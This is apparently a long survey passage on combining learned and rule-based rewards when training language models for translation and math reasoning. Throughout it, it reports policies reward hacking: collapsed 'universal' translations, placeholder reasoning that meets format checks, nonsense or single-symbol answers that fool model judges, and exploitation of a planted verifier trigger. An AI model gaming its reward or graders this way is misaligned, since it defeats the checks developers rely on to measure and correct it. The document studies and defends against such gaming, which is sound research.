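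Disagreement among judges doesn't reveal the errors they share. If every judge scores an answer 0.9, the answer may be worth 0.9, or it may be worth 0.2 and every judge overrates it by 0.7. The scores are the same in both cases, so distinguishing the two requires outside evidence. Afrin and Shihab point out that adding one stronger judge isn't enough to measure shared errors, because its own noise looks like an error common to all the others. They recommend two checks that work differently, such as an exact verifier and a held-out judge.

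*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) is more optimistic and proves that averaging rewards reduces reward hacking. It shows that gains from training on a proxy carry over to the true reward if the two are close on the starting model's outputs, and that averaging brings the proxy closer. But averaging only cancels errors that differ between the rewards, so the errors they share remain.

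*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested averaging the rewards from four evaluators from different developers (Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models). Each evaluator was given a solution to a school mathematics problem and asked whether the answer was correct, and the reward was the average log-probability of "Yes". Training was smoother than with one evaluator, but accuracy still rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to produce wrong solutions with patterns of reasoning that most evaluators scored highly. Using a single evaluator and including the right answer in 1% of its prompts reduced the problem substantially, and helped more than adding three evaluators.

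### Combining scores of unequal accuracy

Averaging is most useful when the scores are about equally accurate. Suppose the learned score's errors have variance σ², the overlap score's have variance kσ², and the errors are independent. The plain average then has error variance (1 + k)σ²/4, so if k is greater than 3, it is less accurate than the learned score alone. Weighting each score by the inverse of its error variance avoids this, but only if developers can estimate those variances on the outputs that training will produce.

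This may explain why averaging BLEU with a reward model improved agreement with users in Chang and colleagues' test, where the two scores were almost equally accurate. With weaker references, the same average could reduce agreement.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, combined a reward model trained on pairwise choices with one that predicted separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. The second model had much less training data. On prompts unlike the training data, the combination kept improving the gold score under PPO, but with best-of-n sampling it did worse than the pairwise model alone because the second model's scores were weaker.

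Training one network on both ratings and pairwise data, with a separate output for each, worked better than combining two finished models. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the pairwise output as the reward did about as well as averaging both outputs. The ratings had apparently improved the network's shared representation of the text, so a second source of information can help without being part of the final reward. BLEURT's early training on BLEU and ROUGE follows a similar idea.

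*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* also added a learned reward to a word-matching one, normalizing each separately. The word-matching reward required an exact match with the known answer to a reading question, ignoring case and punctuation. The learned reward was the model's own judgement of whether the passage supported the answer. On a benchmark of passages that contradict common knowledge, accuracy was 61.8% with exact matching alone and 70.4% with both rewards. But on held-out questions from the eight training datasets, average accuracy was 62.1% with exact matching alone and 57.0% with both. Most of that difference came from two datasets. On DROP, which often requires counting or arithmetic, accuracy was 50.7% with exact matching alone and 24.2% with both, below the untrained model's 33.3%.

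## Translation models trained on both rewards

One way to test a mixed reward is to take a learned reward that fails on its own and see whether a second score prevents the failure. Yan and colleagues did this with BLEURT, which had led their English-to-German policy to write hotel reviews whatever the source was about. They repeated the training with BLEURT and BERTScore combined, and again with BLEURT and COMET combined. The entropy of the outputs, which had exposed the universal translations, returned to the level of the human translations:

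| Text | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| Human translations | 11.55 |
| Policy trained on BLEURT | 6.58 |
| Policy trained on BLEURT and BERTScore | 11.55 |
| Policy trained on BLEURT and COMET | 11.55 |

Both combinations prevented the collapse. Adding BERTScore kept BLEU and BERTScore roughly level and raised COMET and UniTE. Adding COMET also kept BLEU and BERTScore roughly level, and raised COMET and UniTE by about 14.5%. Training on COMET alone raised COMET and UniTE somewhat less and lowered BLEU.

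Yan and colleagues expected a combination to help by adding information about individual words, which a sentence-level score can miss. BERTScore provides it by matching tokens one by one. COMET doesn't provide it but worked just as well, so the benefit did not require an overlap score. A simpler explanation is that hotel reviews scored so badly on BERTScore and COMET that a policy trained on either combination would have lost far more than it gained by producing them.

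The added metric could also be fairly similar to BLEURT. BLEURT and BERTScore both use the pretrained network BERT, and their scores correlated at 0.82 for translations out of English. Imitating the reference translations, the other remedy that had prevented the collapse, does supply word-level information.

High entropy shows only that the policy stopped repeating whole sentences. The entropy would still have been 11.55 if the policy had added the same meaningless ending to every translation, as one policy trained on BARTScore did. It is easy to notice when a policy produces a hotel review instead of translating a news sentence, but harder to tell whether adding BLEU to a learned reward improves translations that are already reasonable.

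### BLEU plus COMETKiwi

Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, compared a word-overlap reward, a learned reward and their sum in otherwise identical runs. They used GRPO to train base versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 13,130 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The model writes out its reasoning and then its translation, each between markers. An output in the wrong format earns −3, and one in the right format earns 1 plus a quality score:

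$$S=\begin{cases}\text{BLEU} & \text{overlap reward}\\ \text{COMETKiwi} & \text{learned reward}\\ \text{BLEU}+\text{COMETKiwi} & \text{mixed reward}\end{cases}$$

There was no KL penalty. The results for the larger model were:

| Reward | English to Chinese: BLEU | COMETKiwi | xCOMET | Chinese to English: BLEU | COMETKiwi | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 | 18.23 | 68.27 | 84.99 |
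| BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 | 23.56 | 65.35 | 82.12 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.07 | **72.07** | **79.37** | 16.62 | **71.66** | 86.07 |
| Both | **40.97** | 69.43 | 76.36 | **23.98** | 70.81 | **86.17** |

The mixed reward did better than BLEU alone on all three scores, including BLEU, in both directions. From Chinese to English, training on BLEU alone lowered COMETKiwi and xCOMET by almost 3 points each, and adding COMETKiwi to the reward turned both losses into gains. This is good evidence for adding a learned score to an overlap reward.

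The case for adding BLEU to a learned reward is weaker. From English to Chinese, the mixed reward kept about 70% of the COMETKiwi gain and prevented an 8-point fall in BLEU. But training optimized both scores directly, so they are poor measures of the result. xCOMET, the only score in the table that was not a reward, was 3 points lower with the mixed reward than with COMETKiwi alone from English to Chinese, and 0.1 points higher from Chinese to English.

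xCOMET is not a fully independent judge, because it belongs to the same family of metrics as COMETKiwi and is therefore open to metric interference. Its preference for the policy trained on COMETKiwi could reflect better translations or flaws that the two metrics share. Reading the reference should protect xCOMET from some of the exploits that fool COMETKiwi, but nobody rated the translations to check.

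Feng and colleagues summarize each system by averaging the three scores. From English to Chinese, the policy trained on the mixed reward averaged 62.25, ahead of GPT-4o at 61.86 and just behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 62.42, both strong general models from 2024. The policy was trained to raise two of the three scores. On the third, xCOMET, it still beat GPT-4o (76.36 to 75.43) but trailed Claude by almost 2 points.

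Imitating the same 13,130 translations, without reinforcement learning, raised English-to-Chinese COMETKiwi to 67.25 and xCOMET to 74.29, about two thirds of the gain from the mixed reward. From Chinese to English, imitation added only 1 point of COMETKiwi and did not raise xCOMET.

The equal weights probably didn't give the two scores equal influence under GRPO, because a small change of wording can change BLEU greatly. If BLEU varied more than COMETKiwi among the translations of one sentence, it had more influence on the mixed run. That would fit the run's high BLEU, but Feng and colleagues do not report how much each score varied.

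They also tested the policies on English-to-Japanese translation, which was not in the training data. BLEU was 14.9 for the policy trained on BLEU, 14.1 for the one trained on COMETKiwi and 20.3 for the one trained on both. xCOMET, in the same order, was 60.7, 72.0 and 68.5. Training on both rewards therefore produced more overlap with the references than training on BLEU alone. The results for German are less reliable, because the mixed policy's COMETKiwi and xCOMET scores are identical for German to English and German to Chinese, probably because of a copying error.

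BLEU and COMETKiwi score the translation but not the reasoning. Models from the Llama and Tower families often filled the reasoning section with a few words of placeholder text, which was enough to earn the reward for correct format. Feng and colleagues call this format hacking. A better translation metric would not prevent it, since the translation can be good while the reasoning is empty.

### Does falling BLEU prove exploitation?

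Other researchers added BLEU because they thought a learned reward was being exploited. *Translation with Thought* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) aimed to build a model that reasons briefly about easy sentences and at length about hard ones. In early experiments, the team tested five rewards for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: BLEU, COMET, COMETKiwi, and BLEU combined with each of the other two. When they used a learned metric alone as the reward, that metric rose while BLEU fell rapidly.

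Ye and colleagues take this divergence as confirmation of reward hacking. They say the policy raised its score by writing vague paraphrases or copying words from the source. For their final models they therefore used the sum of BLEU and COMET, along with a reward for correct format and a penalty for repetition in the reasoning:

$$r=r_{\text{format}}+\text{BLEU}+\text{COMET}-\lambda\,r_{\text{repetition}}$$

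With this reward, BLEU and the learned metrics rose together, which they describe as validation of the design.

The reported exploitation is plausible, especially with COMETKiwi, which scores translations without a reference. But falling BLEU does not establish it, since freer translations also lower BLEU. Once BLEU is part of the reward, a rise in BLEU shows that training worked, but not that the policy has stopped exploiting COMET.

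Training on COMETKiwi alone raised the English-to-Chinese BLEU of Feng and colleagues' smaller model from 15.9 to 24.3 but lowered the larger model's from 31.1 to 23.1. The two models ended at about the same level. If a fall in BLEU proved exploitation, only the larger model would have exploited COMETKiwi. The reward more likely led both models to a similar style of translation, and BLEU rose or fell depending on where each started.

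A more direct check is to count copied source words, which is easy in translations between English and Chinese because the two languages use different scripts. A bilingual reader could also judge whether paraphrases are vague or just not literal. Without such evidence, the divergence is a good reason to inspect the translations, but it does not show what went wrong.

Ye and colleagues first trained their model to imitate about 7,000 worked examples of translation with reasoning. Three professional translators later compared the final model's output with that of other systems on 100 examples, some from Chinese to English and some from English to Chinese. The table shows their choices alongside the average of BLEU, COMET and COMETKiwi on a larger test set. The trained model has 14 billion parameters and averaged 66.62 on these metrics.

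| Other system | Its automatic average | Trained model better | Other system better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.40 | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.23 | 27.5% | 40.5% | 32% |
| TowerInstruct-13B | 64.29 | 54% | 30% | 16% |

The trained model has a higher automatic average than all three other systems, but the translators preferred it only to TowerInstruct, a smaller translation model. They more often chose the output of the two DeepSeek models, each with 671 billion parameters. Metric interference may have inflated the average, because the reward included BLEU and COMET, and COMETKiwi is closely related to COMET. But the translators judged only 100 examples, a small sample, particularly for the narrow result against DeepSeek-R1. The larger test set also included German and covered eight domains, while the translators saw text from five.

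A language model also sorted the errors of eight systems into types. Accuracy errors made up 55.0% of the trained model's errors, compared with 49.8% to 52.6% for the other systems. Its share of style errors was the smallest, at 26.4%. The shares of all error types add up to 100% for each system, so they show what kinds of errors it made but not how many, though Ye and colleagues interpret them as error rates. The trained model may have made more accuracy errors than the others, or the same number and fewer style errors.

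As in Feng and colleagues' experiments, the mixed reward did not control the reasoning. When Ye and colleagues trained without the initial worked examples, three stock sentences, including "I will translate this Chinese sentence into English", made up about 73% of the reasoning in Chinese-to-English translation. Translation quality still improved, but readers could not have used the reasoning to find out how the policy earned its reward.

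### A reward model that predicts BLEU

BLEU can also shape a learned reward without appearing in the reward formula. Li and colleagues turned to this approach after their policy learned to add invented content to subtitles. Their full method repeatedly retrains the reward model to score strong translations above the current policy's translations, then trains the policy on the updated reward model. Each round therefore trains the reward model on the kinds of errors that the policy currently makes.

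In some runs they gave the reward model a second output, which predicts BLEU. The strong translation serves as the reference, so its own BLEU is 1, and the weaker translation gets a score for its overlap with the strong one. Training minimizes the loss for ranking the two translations plus the average absolute error of the prediction:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{RM}}=\mathcal L_{\text{rank}}+\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[\,|\hat b(x,y)-\text{BLEU}(y,y_s)|\,\big],\qquad \alpha=1$$

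Here b̂ is the predicted BLEU of translation y for source x, and y_s is the strong translation.

Li and colleagues predicted BLEU instead of calculating it for two reasons. A single reference may contain errors or unusual wording, and a network that learns from many references may smooth these out. The network can also score translations of new sentences that have no reference. The disadvantage is that predicted BLEU is a learned reward. Calculated BLEU penalizes an invented clause because its words are missing from the reference, whereas the network has to infer from the source that the clause doesn't belong.

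The reward model predicted scores much more accurately when trained with absolute error than with squared error. Its predictions were off by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.93, and it ranked 99.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 97.0%. For one pair with true scores of 1 and 0.64, the model trained with absolute error predicted 0.97 and 0.67, while the one trained with squared error barely distinguished the two, predicting 1.94 and 1.91.

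Li and colleagues then ran three rounds of training on general translation data, with and without the BLEU prediction. The table shows the results after the last round. The training data covered English–Chinese in both directions but included no German.

| Training | English to Chinese: BLEU | COMETKiwi | Chinese to English: BLEU | COMETKiwi | English to German: BLEU | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
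| None (starting model) | 31.50 | 65.41 | 25.60 | 68.61 | **27.23** | **71.53** |
| Imitation | 38.77 | 71.39 | 32.22 | 71.88 | 22.16 | 67.88 |
| Preference score only | 30.14 | 71.91 | 26.73 | 73.28 | 23.96 | 69.81 |
| Preference score and predicted BLEU | **39.39** | **72.60** | **33.42** | **73.61** | 25.25 | 68.74 |

When training used the preference score alone, BLEU fell in each round after the first while COMETKiwi rose. When the BLEU prediction was added, both metrics rose in every round on the two translation directions used in training. The final COMETKiwi advantage of 0.3 to 0.7 points is better evidence than the rise in BLEU, because this training did not use COMETKiwi. It suggests that the BLEU prediction did not simply make the translations more literal at the expense of their meaning.

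A possible explanation is that predicting BLEU supplied information about degrees of quality. The preference data only compare a strong translation with a weak one, and the reward model could tell them apart by style. Predicting BLEU requires the network to give different scores to different weak translations, which is closer to what GRPO needs when it compares several outputs of one policy.

The benefit did not extend to German, where the BLEU prediction raised BLEU by 1.3 points but lowered COMETKiwi by 1.1. The German-to-English results showed the same pattern with smaller differences. Both trained policies also scored below the starting model. In the trained directions, the combined reward was only slightly better than imitation, though it lost less BLEU in German.

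Li and colleagues also did not use the BLEU prediction for subtitles, the task on which the exploitation had occurred, because GPT-4o had written the strong translations and they had no genuine references. Retraining the reward model was the only remedy they tested on subtitles. It raised GPT-4o's average rating of the translations from 3.26 in the first round to 3.68 in the second, on a scale from 1 to 4, but the rating fell to 3.53 in the third while the COMETKiwi score kept rising. This instability was one reason they introduced the BLEU prediction, but they did not test whether the prediction would stop the policy from inventing subtitle content.

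### Successive repairs to a reference-free reward

Translations into many of the world's languages have no references at all, so developers cannot use BLEU or learn to predict it from good translations. Liu and colleagues, who had catalogued the flaws of quality-estimation metrics, tried to repair such a metric for 101 languages. Their method, WALAR, needs only untranslated text. They built its reward in several steps, and some of the repairs created new weaknesses:

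1. MetricX scores the translation from the source alone. It can overlook invented or missing content.
2. A word-alignment score checks whether each source word has a counterpart in the translation, and each translated word a counterpart in the source. Like MetricX, it does not depend on the language, so the policy could still answer in the wrong one.
3. A language detector called GlotLID checks that the translation is in the requested language. But a copied source word aligns perfectly with itself, so the alignment score encourages the policy to mix source words into its translations. GlotLID often fails to notice such mixtures.
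4. A second program, MaskLID, finds the passages in another language and removes them. GlotLID and the alignment score then use only what is left, so copied words no longer earn credit.

To find matching words, the alignment score compares embeddings from BGE-M3, a multilingual network. It counts a pair only if the similarity is high enough both from source to translation and from translation to source. With m source words, n translated words and a matched pairs, the score is

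$$r_{\text{align}}=\frac{2a}{m+n}$$

This is the same F1 calculation as in ROUGE-1, but the matches are between two languages and come from a trained network. The complete reward uses the language check as a gate and adds the other two scores:

$$r=\begin{cases}-25 & \text{if the language is wrong}\\ r_{\text{MetricX}}+20\,r_{\text{align}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Since −25 is the lowest MetricX score, an answer in the wrong language cannot score higher than one in the right language. The other penalties depend on how many words fail to match. Suppose a source has 20 words and the translation matches them one to one. Adding an invented clause of eight words lowers the alignment score from 1 to 0.83 and the reward by 3.3 points, equal to about three minor errors on the MetricX scale. Leaving out "not" lowers the alignment score to 0.97 and the reward by only 0.5 points. The alignment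 score also ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same score. For such errors, the reward still depends mainly on MetricX.

Liu and colleagues trained three models with this reward. For one of them, LLaMAX3, they also tried imitation, in which they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and trained the model to copy the one with the highest reward. The table averages the results over many language pairs, up to 1,414 for multilingual BLEU.

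| Model | Training | Multilingual BLEU | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMAX3, 8 billion parameters | none | 17.27 | 64.97 | −7.42 |
| | imitation of high-reward samples | 18.82 | 67.27 | −6.70 |
| | reinforcement learning | 19.49 | 71.34 | −5.40 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | none | 13.75 | 54.06 | −11.79 |
| | reinforcement learning | 14.25 | 57.90 | −10.42 |
| TranslateGemma, 4 billion | none | 16.01 | 63.16 | −8.32 |
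| | reinforcement learning | 16.97 | 66.14 | −6.75 |

LLaMAX3's BLEU collapsed when MetricX was the only reward, but BLEU rose for all three models with the full reward. This rise is more informative than one after training on BLEU, because the full reward used no reference translations. The gains were uneven, and Qwen3's BLEU on translations into English fell slightly, from 29.2 to 28.6.

Reinforcement learning also improved on imitation, although both used the same reward. For LLaMAX3, imitation achieved about 70% of reinforcement learning's gain in BLEU and 36% of its gain in xCOMET. If the policy had mainly been exploiting the reward, stronger optimization should have raised the reward without raising BLEU. The result suggests that this reward could be optimized more strongly than by selecting the best of 32 samples without the policy mainly exploiting it, but it doesn't show how much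 more strongly.

Liu and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash, a general language model from Google, rate LLaMAX3's translations against references. The average rating rose from 57.25 to 67.03 out of 100, and the rating instructions describe translations above 66 as having only minor issues. Liu and colleagues added a human evaluation.

GlotLID checks whether translations are in the right language, both for the reward during training and when xCOMET, MetricX and Gemini score the finished models. A translation in the wrong language could therefore escape the penalty both times if GlotLID misidentifies it as the right one. The references used in the evaluation would still help BLEU and the learned judges detect it.

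### A study in which BLEU lowered the score

One recent study found that adding BLEU made a learned reward worse. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to translate between Tibetan and Chinese, aiming to add a language without damaging the model's existing abilities. They argued that rewarding particular words makes training too rigid. Their learned reward uses a network to turn the translation and the reference into vectors, then measures how similar the vectors are. A separate check rewards output written only in the correct script.

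They first trained the model to imitate 5,000 translations and then used GRPO on about 90,000 more. To compare rewards, they measured the average similarity between translations and references:

| Reward | Similarity |
|---|---|
| None (after the first 5,000 examples) | 0.5593 |
| Similarity and script check | **0.7164** |
| BLEU and script check | 0.6375 |
| BLEU, similarity and script check | 0.6175 |
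| BLEU and similarity, no script check | 0.2312 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BLEU limits the policy's search for other ways to express the same meaning. But this comparison scores translations only by similarity, the reward they prefer, so it favours the policy trained on similarity alone even if its translations are no better. BLEU scores for the same runs would show how much word overlap that policy lost, and a judge unrelated to either reward could show which translations were best.

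This bias does not explain why adding the similarity reward to BLEU and the script check lowered similarity from 0.6375 to 0.6175, when training should have raised it. The drop may be noise, or the rewards may have been poorly scaled. It is hard to attribute the drop to overlap being a bad measure of meaning, because BLEU by itself led to higher similarity than the combination did.

The collapse to 0.2312 is also hard to interpret as exploitation. Without the script check, the policy often mixed Tibetan and Chinese. This mixing should lower BLEU and clearly lowered similarity, so neither reward seems to have favoured it by the end of training. One possible cause of the collapse is that the similarity reward is zero below a threshold, which Zhang and colleagues set near the level reached after the first 5,000 examples. Once all the translations of a sentence fall below that threshold, this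 reward no longer distinguishes better translations from worse ones.

Another result in the study weakens the argument that learning particular words harms meaning. A model trained by imitation on all the data reached a similarity of 0.8282, well above the 0.7164 of the model trained on the similarity reward, and its BLEU was also higher (0.60 against 0.45). In blind comparisons, GPT-5.2 preferred the imitation model's translations 59.2% of the time and the reinforcement-learning model's 33.5% of the time.

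Reinforcement learning did preserve the model's other abilities better. The average score on a Chinese reading test was 47.0 after reinforcement learning and 41.8 after full imitation. GPT-5.2 also chose the reinforcement-trained model's Tibetan headlines more often, by 51.2% to 35.1%, even though they overlapped less with the references. Headlines allow more freedom than translations, so a reward based on meaning may have a greater advantage there. But Zhang and colleagues compared rewards with and without BLEU only for translation.

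The two studies' results are more alike than their opposite conclusions suggest. Adding BLEU to COMETKiwi also lowered both learned scores for English-to-Chinese translation. Feng and colleagues included BLEU in the final average and judged the mixture the best balance, while Zhang and colleagues counted only similarity and judged BLEU harmful. Neither study asked people whether the extra overlap made the translations better.

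The table lists the combinations, the judges and the weaknesses that each reward or evaluation left open.

| Study | Combined reward | Judges | What remained exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | BLEURT with BERTScore or COMET | other metrics; entropy of outputs | flaws common to the metrics; repeated endings, which entropy misses |
| Feng and colleagues | BLEU and COMETKiwi | both rewards and xCOMET | errors that both rewards miss; placeholder reasoning |
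| Ye and colleagues | BLEU and COMET | both rewards and COMETKiwi; three translators | errors that both rewards miss; reasoning that neither metric reads |
| Li and colleagues | preference score and predicted BLEU | BLEU and COMETKiwi | errors in the network that produces both scores |
| Liu and colleagues | MetricX and word alignment, after a language check | metrics with references; Gemini; people | reversed meanings that MetricX misses; text that fools the language detector |
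| Zhang and colleagues | BLEU and sentence similarity, with and without a script check | sentence similarity only | anything the similarity network overrates |

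## Answer matching and model judges in reasoning tasks

A sentence has many good translations, so it is hard to tell whether a policy's translations have improved. But many mathematics problems have one right answer, so a program called a verifier can check the policy's final answer against an answer key. A rule-based verifier uses handwritten rules to compare text and simplify formulas. A model-based verifier uses a language model to judge whether the answer matches the key.

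Suppose the reference answer to a geometry problem is π/4 and the policy answers 45°. The two are equal, but common rule-based verifiers reject 45° because it is written differently. A language model judge can usually recognize that they match, but it may also accept a wrong answer or an output that contains no answer.

### How each error affects training

Suppose a policy trained with GRPO writes eight answers to this problem. Three are π/4, one is 45°, and four are wrong. A rule-based verifier gives the first three a reward of 1 and the others 0. The accepted answers get an advantage of 1.29 and the rest −0.77, so the update discourages the correct 45° as strongly as the wrong answers. If every correct answer in the group is written as 45°, all eight rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing from the problem. The damage is limited, because the policy can still earn the reward by solving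 problems and writing its answers in a form the rule accepts.

A false acceptance can do more harm. If a model-based verifier accepts a meaningless output on a problem that the policy can't solve, that output may be the only one of eight to receive a reward. Its advantage is then 2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. The same output may also be accepted on every other problem, whereas a correct solution would be rewarded on only one.

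Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. If a verifier accepts wrong answers at a rate a and misses right ones at a rate m, and both errors are random, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb E[r\mid r^*]=a+(1-a-m)\,r^*$$

where r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Random errors therefore shrink the gap between right and wrong answers to 1 − a − m without reversing it, as long as a and m add up to less than 1. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one rule-based verifier missed 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, which leaves a gap of 0.90. A language model missed 16.2% and accepted 33.6%, which leaves 0.50.

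Training can tolerate a lot of random error in the rewards. In one experiment in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the policy reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But another model collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30%.

The formula no longer applies once the policy can trigger an error deliberately. In another experiment, researchers trained a policy on arithmetic tasks after planting a flaw that made the verifier accept any answer containing a certain word. The policy ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for one trained without the flaw. When a planted trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

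Rejecting correct answers also harms training. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. A policy trained with these errors fixed scored 54.5, compared with 51.8 without the fix.

### DeepSeek-R1's choice of rules

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with only rule-based rewards, one for the answer and one, weighted equally, for the format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that neural reward models were not used on reasoning tasks because they are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Failure to recognize correct answers was probably less of a problem than usual, because the prompts told the model to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box.

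The paper's published evidence comes from a reward model for helpfulness, which DeepSeek used for general requests when training the later model, R1. As the helpfulness reward rose, performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, and used rule-based rewards for reasoning problems throughout. The paper doesn't report an experiment with a neural reward on mathematics.

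### Consulting a model only when the rule rejects

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how often each kind of verifier fails and then used the verifiers to train policies. They collected 8,000 answers to problems from four mathematics datasets and had GPT-4o label each as right or wrong. On a sample of 1,000 labels, GPT-4o agreed closely with two human annotators (kappa 0.93).

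When a rule-based verifier accepted an answer, it was right at least about 99% of the time, but Huang and colleagues report that rules rejected 14% of right answers on average. The 14% figure matches the results for the simplest of their three verifiers, which mainly compares strings. The other two, which parse mathematical notation, rejected 7% to 8%. On general science questions, the three rejected between 42% and 65%. Rules also rejected more right answers from stronger models, because these models solve problems whose answers are more complicated. A policy may therefore lose more of its training signal as it improves.

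Huang and colleagues combined the two kinds of verifier by applying the rule first and consulting a language model only when the rule rejected an answer. With this order, the combination misses a right answer only if both reject it. But it accepts a wrong answer if either one does:

$$m=m_{\text{rule}}\cdot m_{\text{model}},\qquad a=1-(1-a_{\text{rule}})(1-a_{\text{model}})$$

The model's two rates are measured on answers that the rule rejected, so the model recovers some correct answers that the rule missed. But the rule does not protect against the model's false acceptances, because it passes nearly every wrong answer on to the model. Requiring both to accept would guard against those false acceptances but would not recover the correct answers that the rule missed.

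On the labelled answers, the combination accepted about 3 percentage points more of the right answers than the rule alone, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were right. The table shows the results of training Qwen2.5-7B with different verifiers, using the best checkpoint of each trained policy. Each mathematics column is an average over six benchmarks after training on one of two datasets.

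| Verifier | DeepscaleR | Skywork-OR1 | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rule only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rule, then a general model | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rule, then General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rule, then the team's own verifier | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The last row shows what the formula for a predicts. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their own verifier from the general model in the third row. Among answers that the rule rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of right ones the verifier recognized from 49% to 62%, and the answers it accepted were also right more often. After about 450 training steps on DeepscaleR, however, the verifier's reward rose sharply while the policy's scores from GPT-4o, a held-out judge, kept falling. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or long stretches of meaningless text.

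Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because General-Verifier is also fine-tuned and the policies trained with it showed no sign of hacking. The general model also accepted many nonsense answers when Huang and colleagues tested it directly, but the policy trained with it never exploited this. They suspect the policy wasn't strong enough to find the flaw. Chance may also matter, since Gupta and Joshi describe a judge whose policy collapsed in five of ten runs that differed only in random seed. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is safe.

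A verifier that gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning resisted both nonsense answers and exploitation in training. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Raychev and colleagues also got better policies from verdict-only judges when training models to write stories, though their gold judge was also verdict-only.

All these verifiers were exploited even though they were given the correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that many model judges can approve outputs with almost no content. Retraining the judges on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 contentless ones labelled as wrong brought these approvals close to zero without reducing agreement with people. The researchers tested the retrained judges on a fixed list of outputs, so a policy in training could still find others that the judges would approve.

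### Keeping a reward model within bands

Huang and colleagues let the model overrule the rule. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, instead let a reward model grade answers only within limits that the rule sets. Their method, HERO, works as follows for each group of answers to one problem:

1. The rule accepts or rejects each answer.
2. The reward model, which has no access to the answer key, scores all of them.
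3. HERO rescales the scores of the rejected answers to run from −α to α, and those of the accepted answers to run from 1 − β to 1 + β.

For the rejected answers, the formula is

$$\hat r=\alpha\Big(2\,\frac{s-s_{\text{low}}}{s_{\text{high}}-s_{\text{low}}+\epsilon}-1\Big)$$

where s is the reward model's score for the answer, s_low and s_high are the lowest and highest scores among the rejected answers, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. With α = β = 0.05, the best rejected answer earns at most 0.05 and the worst accepted one earns at least 0.95. A nonsense answer that gets an enormous score from the reward model still earns far less than any accepted answer. This removes most of the benefit of fooling the reward model, provided that the rule rejects the nonsense and accepts at least one other answer in the group.

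If the rule rejects every answer, the bands offer less protection. GRPO's usual division by the spread cancels the narrow range of the rewards, so the reward model's scores alone determine which answers to reinforce. HERO also adds the most information in these groups, because the rule alone would give no signal. HERO only partly corrects the rule's wrong rejections. A correct 45° can rank first among the rejected answers, but it still earns no more than 0.05 if the rule has accepted another answer.

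Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on problems that a rule could check easily, on problems where the rule often failed, and on a mixture. Each cell gives accuracy on easy-to-check test problems, then on hard-to-check ones:

| Training problems | Reward model only | Rule only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
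| Mixed | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO did best throughout, but its lead over the reward model was smallest when it trained on hard-to-check problems. This fits the analysis above, since the rule probably rejected whole groups more often on those problems.

A plain weighted sum of the two rewards did little better than the rule alone. With the best weights, the sum scored 58.7 on the easy-to-check tests and 61.4 on one of the hard-to-check sets, compared with 58.3 and 61.0 for the rule. HERO scored 62.0 and 73.2, partly because it gave more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores varied widely. Without that emphasis, it scored 60.8 and 69.4, so the bands still did better than the sum.

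When Tao and colleagues trained with the reward model alone on hard-to-check problems, the average reward rose from below 5 to above 40 within 150 steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero. The 55.1 in the table presumably comes from a checkpoint before the collapse. Training with the same reward model on easy-to-check problems remained stable. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that a policy might still exploit the reward model's remaining influence in HERO, and that HERO depends on a reliable rule.

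### A judge's errors and a rubric's omissions

Questions that ask for medical advice or a scientific explanation rarely have an answer that a rule can check. For these tasks, developers often use rubric rewards, which score each response against a checklist of weighted criteria specific to the prompt, such as "mentions when to see a doctor".

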